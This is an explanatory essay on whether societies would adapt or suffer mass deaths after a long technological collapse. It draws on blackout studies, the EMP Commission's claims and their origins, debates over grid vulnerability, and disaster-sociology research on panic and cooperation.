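# Would people adapt or mostly die if modern technology failed?

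## What losing technology means and what modern life depends on

Modern societies depend on electricity, fuel and communications, and on the industry that keeps them running. Disaster researchers, food scientists and historians of collapsed states disagree about what would happen if people lost these for a long time. Some think most people would die, others think communities would reorganise and most people would adapt, and a third group expects humanity to survive, but only after very heavy losses.

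Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much food a region can grow without diesel or how strangers treat one another once the shops are empty. Much of it arises because people picture different events. A writer thinking of a city without power for four days and one thinking of a continent without power for ten years can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The word "technology" adds to the confusion because it covers things that fail in different ways.

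### Tools, infrastructure and knowledge

Losing a single tool, such as a phone, is a minor problem as long as factories still make phones, shops sell them and a network carries the calls.

Infrastructure means the shared systems that deliver electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. Researchers also use "critical infrastructure" and "lifelines" for much the same thing. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reserves "critical infrastructure" for systems whose failure would endanger a nation's security, and "lifelines" for critical systems that spread over a wide area as networks. Undamaged equipment can stop working when the infrastructure it relies on fails. In December 2015, Storm Desmond flooded the main electricity substation in Lancaster, a city in north-west England, and cut off power to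 61,000 properties. Cash machines and petrol pumps stopped working, and so did gas-fired central heating, because its pumps run on electricity (Adaptation Scotland, *How would your area cope with four days of no electricity*, 2016).

Knowledge, the ability to make or do a thing, can be missing even when everything else is in place. A dairy farm without power, for example, needs people who can milk by hand, because cows that miss a milking or two can develop udder infections and die. *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, ruled out hand milking because it takes a lot of practice and strength. Railway staff, however, could still set many points by hand.

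These losses happen at different speeds. A power grid can fail in seconds, while tools wear out over months and years once nobody makes spare parts. Knowledge usually disappears most slowly, as the people who have it die without teaching it, though some skills, such as hand milking, are already gone from most of the farms that would need them.

### How a power cut spreads

Nearly every other system needs electricity at some point, so researchers usually trace how systems depend on each other by studying a long power cut. Petermann and colleagues imagined one lasting at least two weeks across several German federal states, and traced its effects on each sector hour by hour using expert reports, interviews with operators and records of earlier blackouts. Their figures describe Germany between about 2005 and 2010, and some rest on thin evidence, so they are a better guide to the order of events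 than to their timing.

Telephones fail early in a power cut. A home phone that runs through an internet router fails at once, because the router has no battery. An old analogue handset gets its power through the telephone line and works until the batteries in the local exchange run flat, which takes between 15 minutes and 8 hours. Mobile masts last about as long. In Lancaster, most mobile coverage failed within an hour, according to Networks' *So much more than blackout*. About half of Germany's 39 million fixed lines were still analogue in 2009, but customers were already moving to internet telephony, so more homes today would probably lose their phones immediately.

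When the power fails, traffic lights go out and junctions jam. The jams ease within a day or so because drivers run out of fuel. Filling stations cannot pump petrol out of their tanks without power, and hardly any in Germany had an emergency generator. Electric trains stop wherever they are and block the diesel trains behind them.

Water takes a little longer to fail. Most German drinking water comes out of the ground, and electric pumps raise it, move it through treatment and keep the mains under pressure. Mains pressure of four to six bar can lift water at most about 40 to 60 metres, so tall buildings need their own booster pumps, and their upper floors lose water as soon as these stop. Outlying and high-lying districts lose water next, as the mains pressure drops. Homes lower down have water until the storage tanks and water towers empty, which on average takes less than a day. A waterworks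 with a generator can keep running at perhaps 30 to 60 per cent of normal output, with fuel for about five days.

Sewers need that water too. Toilets account for over a quarter of household use, and when less water goes down the pipes, solids settle and block them. The pumps that lift sewage over rising ground often have no backup power, so in a blackout the sewage leaks out. Treatment plants generally have generators, but once these stop, raw sewage goes into the rivers. The bacteria that clean the water survive four or five days of shutdown, after which operators have to grow new cultures to get the plant working again. Improvisation can help for a while. When a snowstorm blacked out the Münsterland, in western Germany, in 2005, crews with mobile generators emptied the pumping stations into slurry tankers and drove the sewage to the next downhill stretch of sewer.

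Germany also keeps about 5,200 emergency wells that do not depend on the mains. Planners allow 15 litres per person per day, compared with normal use of 122 litres. An average well, producing six cubic metres an hour for 15 hours a day, would serve 6,000 people at that rate. All the wells together would serve about 31 million, far less than half the population.

Card payments stop almost immediately when the power fails. When Spain and Portugal lost power for several hours in April 2025, millions of people could not pay by card or travel by train (Müller, 2025, *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared for such an emergency*). Cash machines fail too. Large banks can hand out cash over the counter for some days, but the security firms that transport it soon cannot move enough. The average German had about 118 euros in cash.

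In a long power cut, there would be plenty of food in warehouses, but it would be hard to get it to shops. The warehouses that supply German shops held about 22 days of frozen goods and 18 days of goods that need no chilling, at normal rates of sale. Their generators lasted 34 hours on average, but that figure comes from a survey of only eight companies, whose answers ranged from two hours to "permanently". Without refrigeration, the frozen stock holds its temperature for about a day. Without scanners, loading ramps, telephones and diesel, the rest is very hard to ship, and shop shelves empty in two to five days. In a small survey in the Münsterland, half of households had food for three days or more, when the government recommended fourteen. Farm generators have fuel for about 24 hours, after which the ventilation stops in sheds that hold thousands of pigs or chickens.

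Hospitals are the best prepared of the services that people turn to, but their generators typically supply only 5 to 10 per cent of the building's normal power. That is enough for emergency operating theatres, ventilators and blood fridges, but not for scanners, kitchens or general hot water. Hospitals also receive more patients during a power cut, because most dialysis centres have no backup power and, in one German state, only about a third of nursing homes had any.

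The table sets out the estimates of Petermann and colleagues in roughly the order in which the reserves run out.

| Reserve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Batteries in local telephone exchanges and mobile masts | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Emergency services' radio stations | 4 to 8 hours (analogue), 2 hours (the digital network replacing it) |
| Nursing-home generators, where there are any | a few hours |
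| Water in tanks and towers | a few hours to 1 day |
| Farm generators | about 24 hours |
| Food-warehouse generators | 34 hours on average |
| Hospital generators | 1 to 2 days |
| Food on shop shelves | 2 to 5 days |
| Waterworks and sewage-plant generators | about 5 days |
| Generators at large banks | about 1 week |

Most of the longer reserves in the table depend on a tank of diesel. Germany would have enough diesel in such a crisis, because the law requires it to hold large petroleum stocks, and much of this is in above-ground tanks from which tanker lorries can fill by gravity. Delivering it to thousands of generators at once would be harder. Tankers need passable roads, and dispatchers need telephones to find out who is about to run out, but the telephones themselves depend on generators that need diesel. Engineers call it a cascading failure when one failure causes the next. Even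 Ontario, which had equipped itself well after an ice storm in 1998, had trouble in the great North American blackout of 2003, when its telephone companies struggled to refuel their generators.

### Disaster, technological collapse and societal collapse

A disaster is an event that overwhelms local people and services, so that they need outside help. In the German scenario, health care would reach that point by the end of the first week at the latest.

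A technological collapse is the loss of most infrastructure and industry over a wide area for months or longer, whatever the cause. The German scenario is much smaller because it lasts weeks, and factories, refineries and power stations outside the blackout area keep working.

Societal collapse means a large and lasting loss of a society's population, government or organisation. It has happened to many societies that never had electricity. Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about whether a society that has electricity would collapse if it lost it. If anything prevents collapse, it is resilience, the ability of a community to keep people alive during a disruption and to reorganise afterwards.

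The usual measure of the harm is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected for that place and season without the event. It includes people an official count can easily miss, such as a patient whose heart stops on the stairs of a building with no working lift.

### Length, width, outside help and the cause

How long the loss lasts matters because reserves run out. A power cut of a few hours, like the one in Spain and Portugal, ends before most of them are gone. When Typhoon Faxai struck the Tokyo region in 2019, full restoration in the worst-hit prefecture, Chiba, took about two weeks, and by then every reserve in the table would have run out unless somebody had refilled it. Yang and colleagues note that a month after Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico had less than 20 per cent of its electricity back. In an outage that long, people depend on what they can produce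 rather than what they have stored.

The width of a blackout is the size of the area that loses power. A wider blackout affects more people and can also make backups useless, because engineers design most of them for small failures. The big trunk exchanges in the telephone network have far better emergency power than the local ones, which is sensible if one district loses its supply. In a wide blackout all the local exchanges fail, so no call reaches the trunk exchange even though it still has power. Food companies' emergency plans also assumed the loss of only one warehouse, or a few in one region. PreventionWeb's notice of the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) gives the manageable size of the area as the main reason why Lancaster's problems were not more disastrous.

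Whether outside help can arrive depends partly on how large an area is affected, but also on roads, ports, politics and whether anyone outside has something to spare. In Lancaster, mobile generators had restored power to most homes by 7 December, two days after the flood, according to Lancaster University. In the German scenario, lorries bring food from the unaffected states, the army sets up canteens, and banks bus staff to offices that still have power. Nearly all of that help depends on the unaffected states, and a worldwide failure would leave no unaffected area to provide it.

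Finally, recovery time depends on whether the cause is still active. Repair crews can start once a storm passes, though further damage may set them back. In Lancaster, it cut power again to up to 42,000 homes, and full supply took six days to return, according to Kemp (2017) in *Living Without Electricity*. Other causes can last longer. Petermann and colleagues include epidemics and terrorist attacks among the possible origins of a long blackout. An epidemic would continue to keep engineers at home, and an attacker who has found a way into the grid may use it again. A region with the same damage and supplies would then wait much longer for power, without knowing how long.

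The definition of a technological collapse specifies a long and widespread loss, but leaves open whether help can come and whether the cause has gone. Two people can both mean the end of the grid across a whole continent, yet one may assume that grain ships will arrive from other continents while the other assumes that none will.

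## The case that most people would die

People who expect most of the population to die usually have in mind a national blackout that lasts a year or more, with little outside help. The best-known version of their case is about the United States and comes from the EMP Commission, a panel that Congress first convened in 2001. An EMP, or electromagnetic pulse, is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. It doesn't directly harm people, but it can damage electronics and power grids over a very wide area. Most of the argument would apply equally to a long blackout with another cause.

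The argument starts from the size of the population. According to the EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017), fewer than 60 million people lived in the United States in the 1800s, and they had the skills and equipment to live without today's infrastructure. About 330 million people live there now.

Very few Americans farm. In 1900, 39 per cent of them, about 30 million people, lived on farms. By the time of the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), the share was under 2 per cent, or about 4.5 million people. The area under cultivation had grown by only 6 per cent since 1900, while the population had roughly quadrupled. Farmers fed the larger population by using machines, fertiliser, pesticides and high-yielding crops, nearly all of which depend on fuel or electricity. Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, told a House committee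 in 2004 that without fuel for farm machinery food production "would simply stop", because the country no longer had the horses and mules that pulled its ploughs in the 1880s. People would miss the harvest and starve the following winter. Weiss and Weiss quote his testimony in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019).

Stored food would not last until a new harvest. American supermarkets hold enough for one to three days, and the regional warehouses that supply them hold about a month's supply, much of it chilled food that would spoil. Many households have food for several days or weeks. Once food runs out, according to the EMP Commission, a person has trouble with simple mental tasks within five days, can do almost nothing after two weeks, and dies after one or two months. Famine deaths would therefore begin in roughly the second or third month.

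The last part of the argument is that nobody would fix the grid in time. Hungry workers would look for food instead of going to work, and a government that could not feed people might lose control. Repair crews need fuel, telephones and pay, which all depend on the grid. Foster, Gjelde and colleagues (2004) warned in the commission's first report, *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States*, that failures could reinforce one another until the country permanently lost some of its ability to support its population.

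The commissioners argued that a national blackout would differ from the many blackouts Americans had coped with because there would be no unaffected area to send help. When Hurricane Lili closed 30 supermarkets in south Louisiana in 2002, nobody died for lack of food or water, because refrigerated lorries arrived from warehouses outside the area. The federal plan for food shortages at the time assumed a disaster affecting about 10,000 people.

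### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Supporters of this view often say that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year, a figure that entered the congressional record from a novel.

William Graham, the commission's chairman, testified before the House Armed Services Committee on 10 July 2008 (*Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2008). At the hearing, Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman who had long pressed the issue, described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In the story, a ship launches a missile that explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down infrastructure across the country. A year later, 90 per cent of Americans are dead. Only 25,000 people are alive in New York City, and even the luckier communities in the hills of North Carolina have lost 80 per cent of their people.

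Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," and added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. He reasoned that a tenth of the population, 30 million, was probably about the number who could survive in a basically rural economy.

Graham's answer gave the novelist's number some official backing, but his commission had not published that number. Its 2004 report warned of irreversible effects without estimating deaths. The preface of its 2008 report warned that "many people may ultimately die" in dense urban and suburban areas, but neither the preface nor the chapter on food gives a death toll.

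Later witnesses stated the figure more firmly. Peter Pry, who had worked on the commission's staff, told a House subcommittee that a solar storm or a nuclear EMP could "kill 9 of 10 Americans", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Hearing: Electric Grid Vulnerable to EMP*. In July 2015 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that one estimate put deaths within a year or so at two-thirds of the population and another put them at 90 per cent. He said the commission's 2008 report dealt with both estimates briefly, according to Power Magazine's *Expert* (2015).

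The EMP Commission itself was vaguer. Its 2017 report described a threat to the survival of most of the population and said that a long blackout could kill "a large fraction" of Americans through societal collapse, disease and starvation. The Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns 'blackout' of electricity, food, water* turned this into a prediction that millions would probably die, which could mean anything from one to ninety per cent of the population.

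Weiss and Weiss searched the hearings, official reports and scientific papers but found no published model behind the 90 per cent figure and could not trace it to a primary source. They also wrote that Graham had given no estimate of deaths. That is true of the 2004 testimony they cited, but they missed his 2008 exchange with Bartlett. His answer to Bartlett, an informed guess of two or three sentences, is the closest thing to a derivation in the record.

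### The arithmetic behind it

Graham's reasoning and the commission's comparison with the 1800s both rely on carrying capacity, the number of people a territory can feed with a particular set of farming methods. If the country can feed K people after the collapse and N people live there now, the share who die is 1 − K/N. With K at 60 million and N at 330 million, that is about 82 per cent. The result depends heavily on which past population one chooses for K.

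| Survivors | When the United States had about that many people | Implied deaths among 330 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Graham's rural economy) | 1860 | 91% |
| 60 million (the commission's comparison) | late 1880s | 82% |
| 76 million | 1900 | 77% |
| 110 million (Woolsey's lower estimate) | early 1920s | 67% |

All four rows use the country's past population as the largest number of people it could have fed. But the United States was not short of food in the 1880s. Its population was growing quickly, and it was exporting grain. A census from that time therefore gives only a minimum for the number of people the land could feed.

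Several other omissions make the comparison too gloomy. Modern American farms grow far more than Americans eat directly. In 2008 the country supplied more than half of the world's net cereal exports, and it feeds much of its maize and soya to animals. Farmers today also have better seed and know far more about soil and plant disease, and everyone knows that boiling water prevents cholera. (Some of the seed advantage would fade, since grain saved from hybrid maize yields less when farmers replant it.)

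The United States also has a great deal of grain in storage. The EMP Commission put private grain stocks at more than 255 million tonnes, or about 770 kilograms for each of 330 million people. A kilogram of dry grain contains roughly 3,400 kilocalories, so at 2,100 kilocalories a day this would last more than three years. The amount varies with the season, and much of it is animal feed in farm states, far from the large cities. Still, there would probably be enough grain, so if most Americans starved in the first year, the main reason would be that nobody could move, grind and share it out. The commission urged the government to plan for that work.

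Confusing output per farmer with yield per acre also makes the position look worse than it is. The commission estimated that the productivity of each farmer had risen more than fiftyfold since 1900, but by its own numbers an acre feeds a little under four times as many people as it did then. The rest of the gain is saved labour. Weiss and Weiss repeat the fiftyfold figure beside the one for acreage, so readers could easily take it for a rise in yield per acre. A country with no working offices or factories would have plenty of spare labour, though most of it would be untrained, but it could not replace lost yield per acre so easily.

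Other omissions make the comparison too hopeful. Farmers in the 1880s had millions of working horses and mules, and the harness, ploughs and blacksmiths they needed. Modern Americans could not breed replacements quickly, since a mare usually has one foal at a time and the foal needs two or three years before it can work. Most people have also lost the skills to farm with horses. The 1880s also had industry, including coal-fired railways that carried grain to the cities, factories that made reapers, and telegraphs that passed on orders. A technological collapse would take away the modern equivalents of these too, so the fact that 60 million people lived with steam power is weak evidence of how many could live without any industry.

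People also live in different places now. Electric pumps let cities grow taller and spread to places where water would not flow by gravity. Americans in the 1880s lived closer to their food and water, in settlements that had grown up around both.

This kind of arithmetic is least able to predict the first year, which is the period the 90 per cent claim covers. Carrying capacity describes how many people a territory can feed year after year, once farmers have adjusted. If people ate the seed grain or missed the planting season, the population could fall well below the number the land could support later. If stocks lasted and farmers adapted quickly, deaths could stay well below the figures in the table.

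### Tainter's theory of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter came to a similar fear by studying ancient states. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, soldiers, roads and record-keepers, all of which need energy in the form of food, labour or fuel. A society usually makes the most rewarding additions first. Each later one takes as much energy or more and brings less benefit, which economists call diminishing marginal returns. Eventually people use so much energy just to keep the system going that they have little left to deal with an invasion or a run of bad harvests. Tainter defined collapse as the loss of a large part of this complexity.

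Rome was one of his main examples. Conquest was profitable at first, because the Romans seized their neighbours' grain, metals and slaves. But a larger empire needed more garrisons, longer communications and a bigger administration. When further conquest was no longer profitable, emperors had to take more from their own subjects. Many people in the western provinces then welcomed the invaders, because the empire took so much from them that it was no longer worth defending.

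Tainter argued that collapse can leave ordinary people better off, since farmers can keep their land and stop paying taxes to the fallen state. He made an exception for people who have neither the opportunity nor the ability to produce their own food, for whom the end of the administration is clearly a disaster. They were a minority in the Roman world but are nearly everyone in a modern industrial country. He therefore expected a modern collapse to kill an overwhelming number of people, although he did not think every ancient collapse had done so.

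The theory gives less support to the rest of the argument. It explains how a society weakens over generations, but a sudden blackout could strike one that still had plenty of reserves. Tainter also thought that a modern country was unlikely to collapse alone, because neighbouring states would prop it up or absorb it. That could help if only the American grid failed, but not if grids failed everywhere. His evidence that returns are already falling in modern economies is open to dispute. The economic historian E. L. Jones, reviewing the book in 1989, found its picture of present-day production costs unconvincingly bleak, and Tainter accepted that a new invention or energy source could raise returns again, at least for a time.

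### How long the grid would stay down

The estimates of mass death are based on a hypothetical power outage of about a year. Whether an outage would last that long depends on which parts of the grid break, and engineers disagree most about this.

An EMP comes in three stages. The first, called E1, lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can damage electronics, including the relays that switch off a power line when something goes wrong. E2 resembles lightning, which most equipment can already withstand. E3 is slower. The explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives a nearly steady current through long power lines. This current can overheat the large transformers that raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near towns, because they work on alternating current. Solar storms have an effect much like E3. Because E1 comes first, it can disable the relays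 that would otherwise protect the transformers from E3.

Some evidence comes from nuclear tests in 1962. An American explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights and damaged a telecommunications relay station in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away. Soviet explosions over Central Asia damaged cables up to 600 kilometres away. When the commission later exposed a sample of modern control systems to a simulated pulse, every one failed in some way.

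Restarting a grid is slow even when nothing is broken. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers normally bring it in from a neighbouring area that still has power. Without one, they begin with hydroelectric plants or small diesel generators, then add power stations and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand balanced. If the two differ too much, the system shuts down and they have to start again. The EMP Commission estimated that restoring a large blacked-out region from its edges would take weeks to months at best.

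Broken transformers would take much longer to replace. Weiss and Weiss put the wait at 12 to 24 months for an American-made unit and nearly three years for a foreign one. Foreign factories supplied 85 per cent of American purchases. Manufacturers build most of these transformers to order, and the world made fewer than 100 a year. Each can cost more than $10 million, so utilities keep few spares. According to a leaked memo from the federal energy regulator, destroying nine key substations and one transformer factory could black out the whole country for 18 months or longer.

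Weiss and Weiss compare three conflicting studies of how many transformers an EMP would destroy. One from 1991 predicted little damage. In 2010 the consultancy Metatech calculated that a single explosion 170 kilometres up would bring down the entire American grid. In 2017 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities fund, found that an explosion would damage only a few widely scattered transformers.

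In April 2019, EPRI estimated that a nominal E1 pulse would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 per cent of the points where transmission lines end, and a stronger one at about 15 per cent. It expected regional blackouts that would cut off about 40 per cent as much load as the 2003 North American blackout. That blackout affected some 50 million people, so a proportional number would be about 20 million. This would be a serious emergency, but unaffected regions could still send help.

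The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, criticised these findings in OTH Journal. Its reviewers objected that EPRI had assumed a single weapon, exploding at heights that would not produce the strongest pulses. Assuming a burst at 200 kilometres instead of 75 cut the peak E1 field by about 65 per cent. For E3, EPRI used a peak of about 35 volts per kilometre, while the commission had calculated 85 from the Soviet tests. EPRI's relays failed at 15 to 80 kilovolts, and the commission's at 3 to 5. EPRI did not identify the models it tested, and it left out power stations and local distribution. The reviewers also pointed out that utilities funded the research and would have to pay for much of the protection.

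Some of these objections are strong, especially the gap between the relay tests. But the reviewers' preferred figures describe a worst case that one explosion cannot fully produce. By their own account, E1 is strongest from a burst at about 75 kilometres and E3 from one at about 150, and a lower burst covers a smaller area. A national blackout with both effects near their peak would probably need several weapons. The reviewers were also not neutral, since they regarded the commission as the leading source of expertise on the subject and wanted the government to adopt its recommendations.

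A power grid that keeps running through a solar storm can suffer more lasting damage than one that shuts down. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid in 93 seconds and left six million people without power for about nine hours. The quick shutdown probably kept the grid's transformers from overheating, though the same storm destroyed one at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. In 2003 a much weaker storm lasted for days over South Africa. The grid there stayed up, but the country lost 12 transformers over the following months, according to testimony in Power Magazine.

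Forecasts for a very large solar storm vary almost as widely as those for an EMP. The National Academy of Sciences published an estimate that full recovery from a repeat of the 1921 storm could take four to ten years, based on a simulation in which 130 million people lost power. A 2013 report for the insurer Lloyd's put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. The American grid's industry-run reliability body expected temporary instability but no widespread transformer damage.

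Protection could be fairly cheap. At the 2015 Senate hearing, the physicist Richard Garwin supported fitting transformers with devices that block the harmful currents. These would cost about $100,000 per transformer, or about $20 million for the roughly 200 most critical ones. Garwin also proposed "rapid islanding", in which operators split the grid into separate areas that match the power stations that still work.

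Even without those measures, a two-year wait for transformers would not necessarily mean two years without any electricity. Foster and colleagues described hydroelectric plants as generally robust against EMP, and older coal plants as sturdier than modern gas ones, with enough fuel on site for a few days to a month. If engineers got some of these plants running, they could supply water pumps, grain mills and refrigerated warehouses while most homes had no power. Graham's scenario of 30 million survivors in a rural economy allows for almost no partial recovery of this kind.

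## The case that people would adapt

The forecast of mass death depends partly on the EMP Commission's prediction that hungry workers would leave their jobs and the government might lose control. Disaster sociologists have studied how people behave when ordinary services fail for more than 70 years, and most of them think this picture of the public is wrong. In their experience, people stay fairly calm, look after one another and find ways to do what is needed. If people behaved like that in a long blackout, they might share out the stored grain, and deaths could be far below 90 per cent.

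### Why the Army paid for the research

The research began because American officials feared that civilians would panic in the next war. In October 1948 a layer of warm air trapped factory fumes over the town of Donora, Pennsylvania. Twenty people died and more than 7,000 fell ill. An Army doctor who investigated was most interested in residents who had symptoms without direct exposure to the fumes. According to Ghamari-Tabrizi's *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, David Dill, scientific director of the Army's Chemical Corps, thought that a gas attack would demoralise more people through fright than it would kill or permanently injure. He couldn't test this on human beings, so he proposed to study accidents.

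The Corps hired the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago to interview survivors of peacetime disasters. Reducing and controlling panic came first on NORC's list of requirements for disaster control, but the researchers mostly found people helping one another. According to Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer (2021), in *Sociology of Disasters*, the military lost interest once the early studies had answered its questions.

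Charles Fritz, who led NORC's field studies, had worked in Germany for the US Strategic Bombing Survey. The survey found that German civilians' morale fell, but that they kept working efficiently for as long as they had the physical means. In Hiroshima, thousands of people returned the day after the bomb to look for relatives, and most of the surviving districts already had electricity again. By 1960 Fritz could draw on 140 field studies of disasters. He told a conference on fallout shelters that man is "a highly adaptive social animal" when he directly faces a clear threat to his existence.

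E. L. Quarantelli, one of NORC's original field researchers, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 with Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas. The center's staff have since completed about 700 studies by travelling quickly to disaster scenes, according to the Disaster Research Center's *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*.

Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, compared this research with the popular belief that people in disasters panic, go into shock, loot and abandon their jobs. They defined panic as flight without consideration for others. One of them had studied it for 20 years and could name only a handful of clear civilian cases that involved more than three or four dozen people. Panic occurs only when people face a sudden threat to their lives in a confined space, see the exits closing and believe that nobody nearby will help them. A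 nightclub fire can produce all of these conditions, but few other disasters do.

Quarantelli and Dynes thought officials had more trouble persuading people to leave. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, more than half the residents of the threatened coast of Texas and Louisiana had over four days' warning. Even so, 35 per cent stayed at home and another 22 per cent only moved elsewhere in their own community.

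### How people reorganise

*Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), which Fritz wrote in 1961, explains the calm and helpfulness. In ordinary life people have conflicting goals and often suffer alone. A disaster gives everybody the same few urgent goals, such as freeing trapped neighbours or finding water, and people can see at once that their work is useful. Since everyone has suffered, rank and class matter less for a while. Sociologists called the result a "therapeutic community", and *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* (1977) describes it as a new social order that emerges after the disaster.

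People also don't have to organise themselves from nothing, because families and workplaces carry on as units. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92 per cent of family members left together. Officials with families in danger usually stay at their posts, though the conflict is very stressful (Quarantelli, 1993, *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*). Fire crews still know how to fight fires. When organisations are slow to start, it is mostly because they don't yet know what has happened.

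Many people take on new roles in a disaster. Quarantelli estimated that survivors typically carry out more than 90 per cent of rescues, usually before outside help arrives. A useful role may also protect people's mental health. British planners in the Second World War expected air raids to cause mass neurosis, but Jones, Woolven and Wessely, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably. They attributed this partly to the constructive work that many civilians did in the war.

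In a disaster, some tasks, such as listing the missing or dealing with large numbers of bodies, belong to no existing organisation. People often form new groups to do them, which sociologists call emergent groups. Their members may be strangers, so loyalty to family and workmates cannot fully explain why they cooperate. In *Everyone for themselves*, the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues suggest that people in the same danger start to think of themselves as one group, and then treat strangers as fellow members.

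The Disaster Research Center sorted the organisations it observed into four types, according to whether their tasks were routine or new and whether their structure existed before the disaster.

| Type | Tasks | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Routine | Existing | City police direct traffic around the damage after a tornado |
| Expanding | Routine | New | A Red Cross branch with a few permanent staff takes on hundreds of volunteers to run shelters |
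| Extending | New | Existing | A construction company uses its crews and machines to dig for survivors |
| Emergent | New | New | A city engineer, a civil defence director, a highway official and an army engineer form a group to coordinate the response to a flood |

These types would probably cope differently with a long blackout. Established and extending organisations have skilled teams, but their vehicles and machines need fuel. Expanding ones need volunteers who have time left after finding food for their own households. Emergent groups need the least equipment and could form in any street, but most of those sociologists have studied broke up once the emergency was over. In a town without power for a year, emergent groups would need to become something more like a permanent local government.

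### Elite panic

Some researchers think frightened officials are more dangerous than frightened crowds. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologist Lee Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess called this "elite panic" and argued that people in power can fear a panic, cause one or panic themselves.

Quarantelli and Dynes described how officials' expectations of the public do harm in disasters. Officials who expect a stampede hold back warnings until the last minute, and those who expect looting put soldiers on the streets. Those who think survivors are helpless send unrequested supplies and hand decisions to outsiders. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, journalists repeated unverified rumours of violence in the mostly Black city. The authorities then told emergency workers to police the survivors, and people died while rescues stalled, according to Peek and colleagues.

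The American writer Rebecca Solnit popularised the argument in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). She described the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, after which residents set up street kitchens while the mayor authorised troops and police to kill looters. Soldiers also forced people out of houses that they might have saved from the fires. Solnit thought that the powerful see any gap in their authority as chaos, and that they have reason to worry when people manage well without them. She also argued that the generosity and even joy she found after disasters show what everyday life could be like if society were organised differently.

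Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, put more weight on self-interest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, defence and intelligence bodies, technology companies and security think tanks wanted a larger role in managing domestic crises. The idea of a fragile public helped them argue for leaving emergencies to experts.

Well-documented cases support the claim that officials' fear of the public can kill people. They are weaker evidence that officials generally behave this way, because Solnit chose striking examples to make a point. In a long blackout, if a government hid how long the power would be off, people would be unable to ration their food. If it used its remaining fuel to guard warehouses, it would have less for moving the grain out of them.

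### Who believes the myths

For *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom to find out whether the people who manage emergencies share the popular beliefs. The participants were 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, 120 football stewards, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The table gives the average ratings.

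| Belief | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Emergencies cause civil disorder | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| Survivors wait helplessly for rescue | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Authorities need to use coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |

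Many people evidently believe both that crowds panic and that survivors help one another. In the survey, the police and safety professionals were neutral about panic in general, while the less trained stewards and the public clearly expected it. This is some evidence against the idea that officials fear the public more than the public fears itself, although the survey didn't include ministers or generals. The police also believed some of the myths, agreeing, for instance, that instinct and emotion overcome reason in emergency crowds.

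People's beliefs also correlated with the policies they preferred. Belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in support for coercion, and belief in mass panic for 19 per cent of the variation in support for withholding information (which every group, on average, opposed). The link between belief in disorder and support for coercion is probably exaggerated, because one of the questions about coercion was worded as if crowds do panic. The researchers also recruited many participants through sympathetic colleagues and personal contacts, and a questionnaire cannot show what a police commander would do in a real emergency.

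Drury and colleagues worry that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If officials keep people uninformed and exclude them from the response, people trust each other less and lose confidence that they can do anything, which makes them more helpless.

### When a state ends and its people remain

Some archaeologists make a similar argument about the distant past. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, was a reply to Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), a bestseller about past societies that destroyed themselves or came close to it. The 2010 book argues that "collapse" often describes the end of a state, with its kings, tax collectors and monuments, while most of its people went on farming, moved away or came under new rulers. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example, more than a thousand years after the royal courts of the southern Maya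 lowlands disappeared.

This correction is useful because abandoned palaces are much easier to notice than villages that carried on, but it fits modern countries less well. The people who outlived those states could mostly grow their own food, and Tainter noted that few people in an industrial country can.

### What the sociologists do not claim

Few disaster sociologists would say that their findings settle what would happen in a technological collapse. Quarantelli and Dynes took a sudden disaster in an American city, such as a tornado or an earthquake, as their typical case. The damage from such a disaster is local, neighbouring towns still have power and shops, and help arrives within hours or days. Peek and colleagues trace this bias towards sudden disasters to early funding, which led researchers to study tornadoes and floods far more than famines or epidemics. A long national blackout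 would probably be more like a famine than a tornado.

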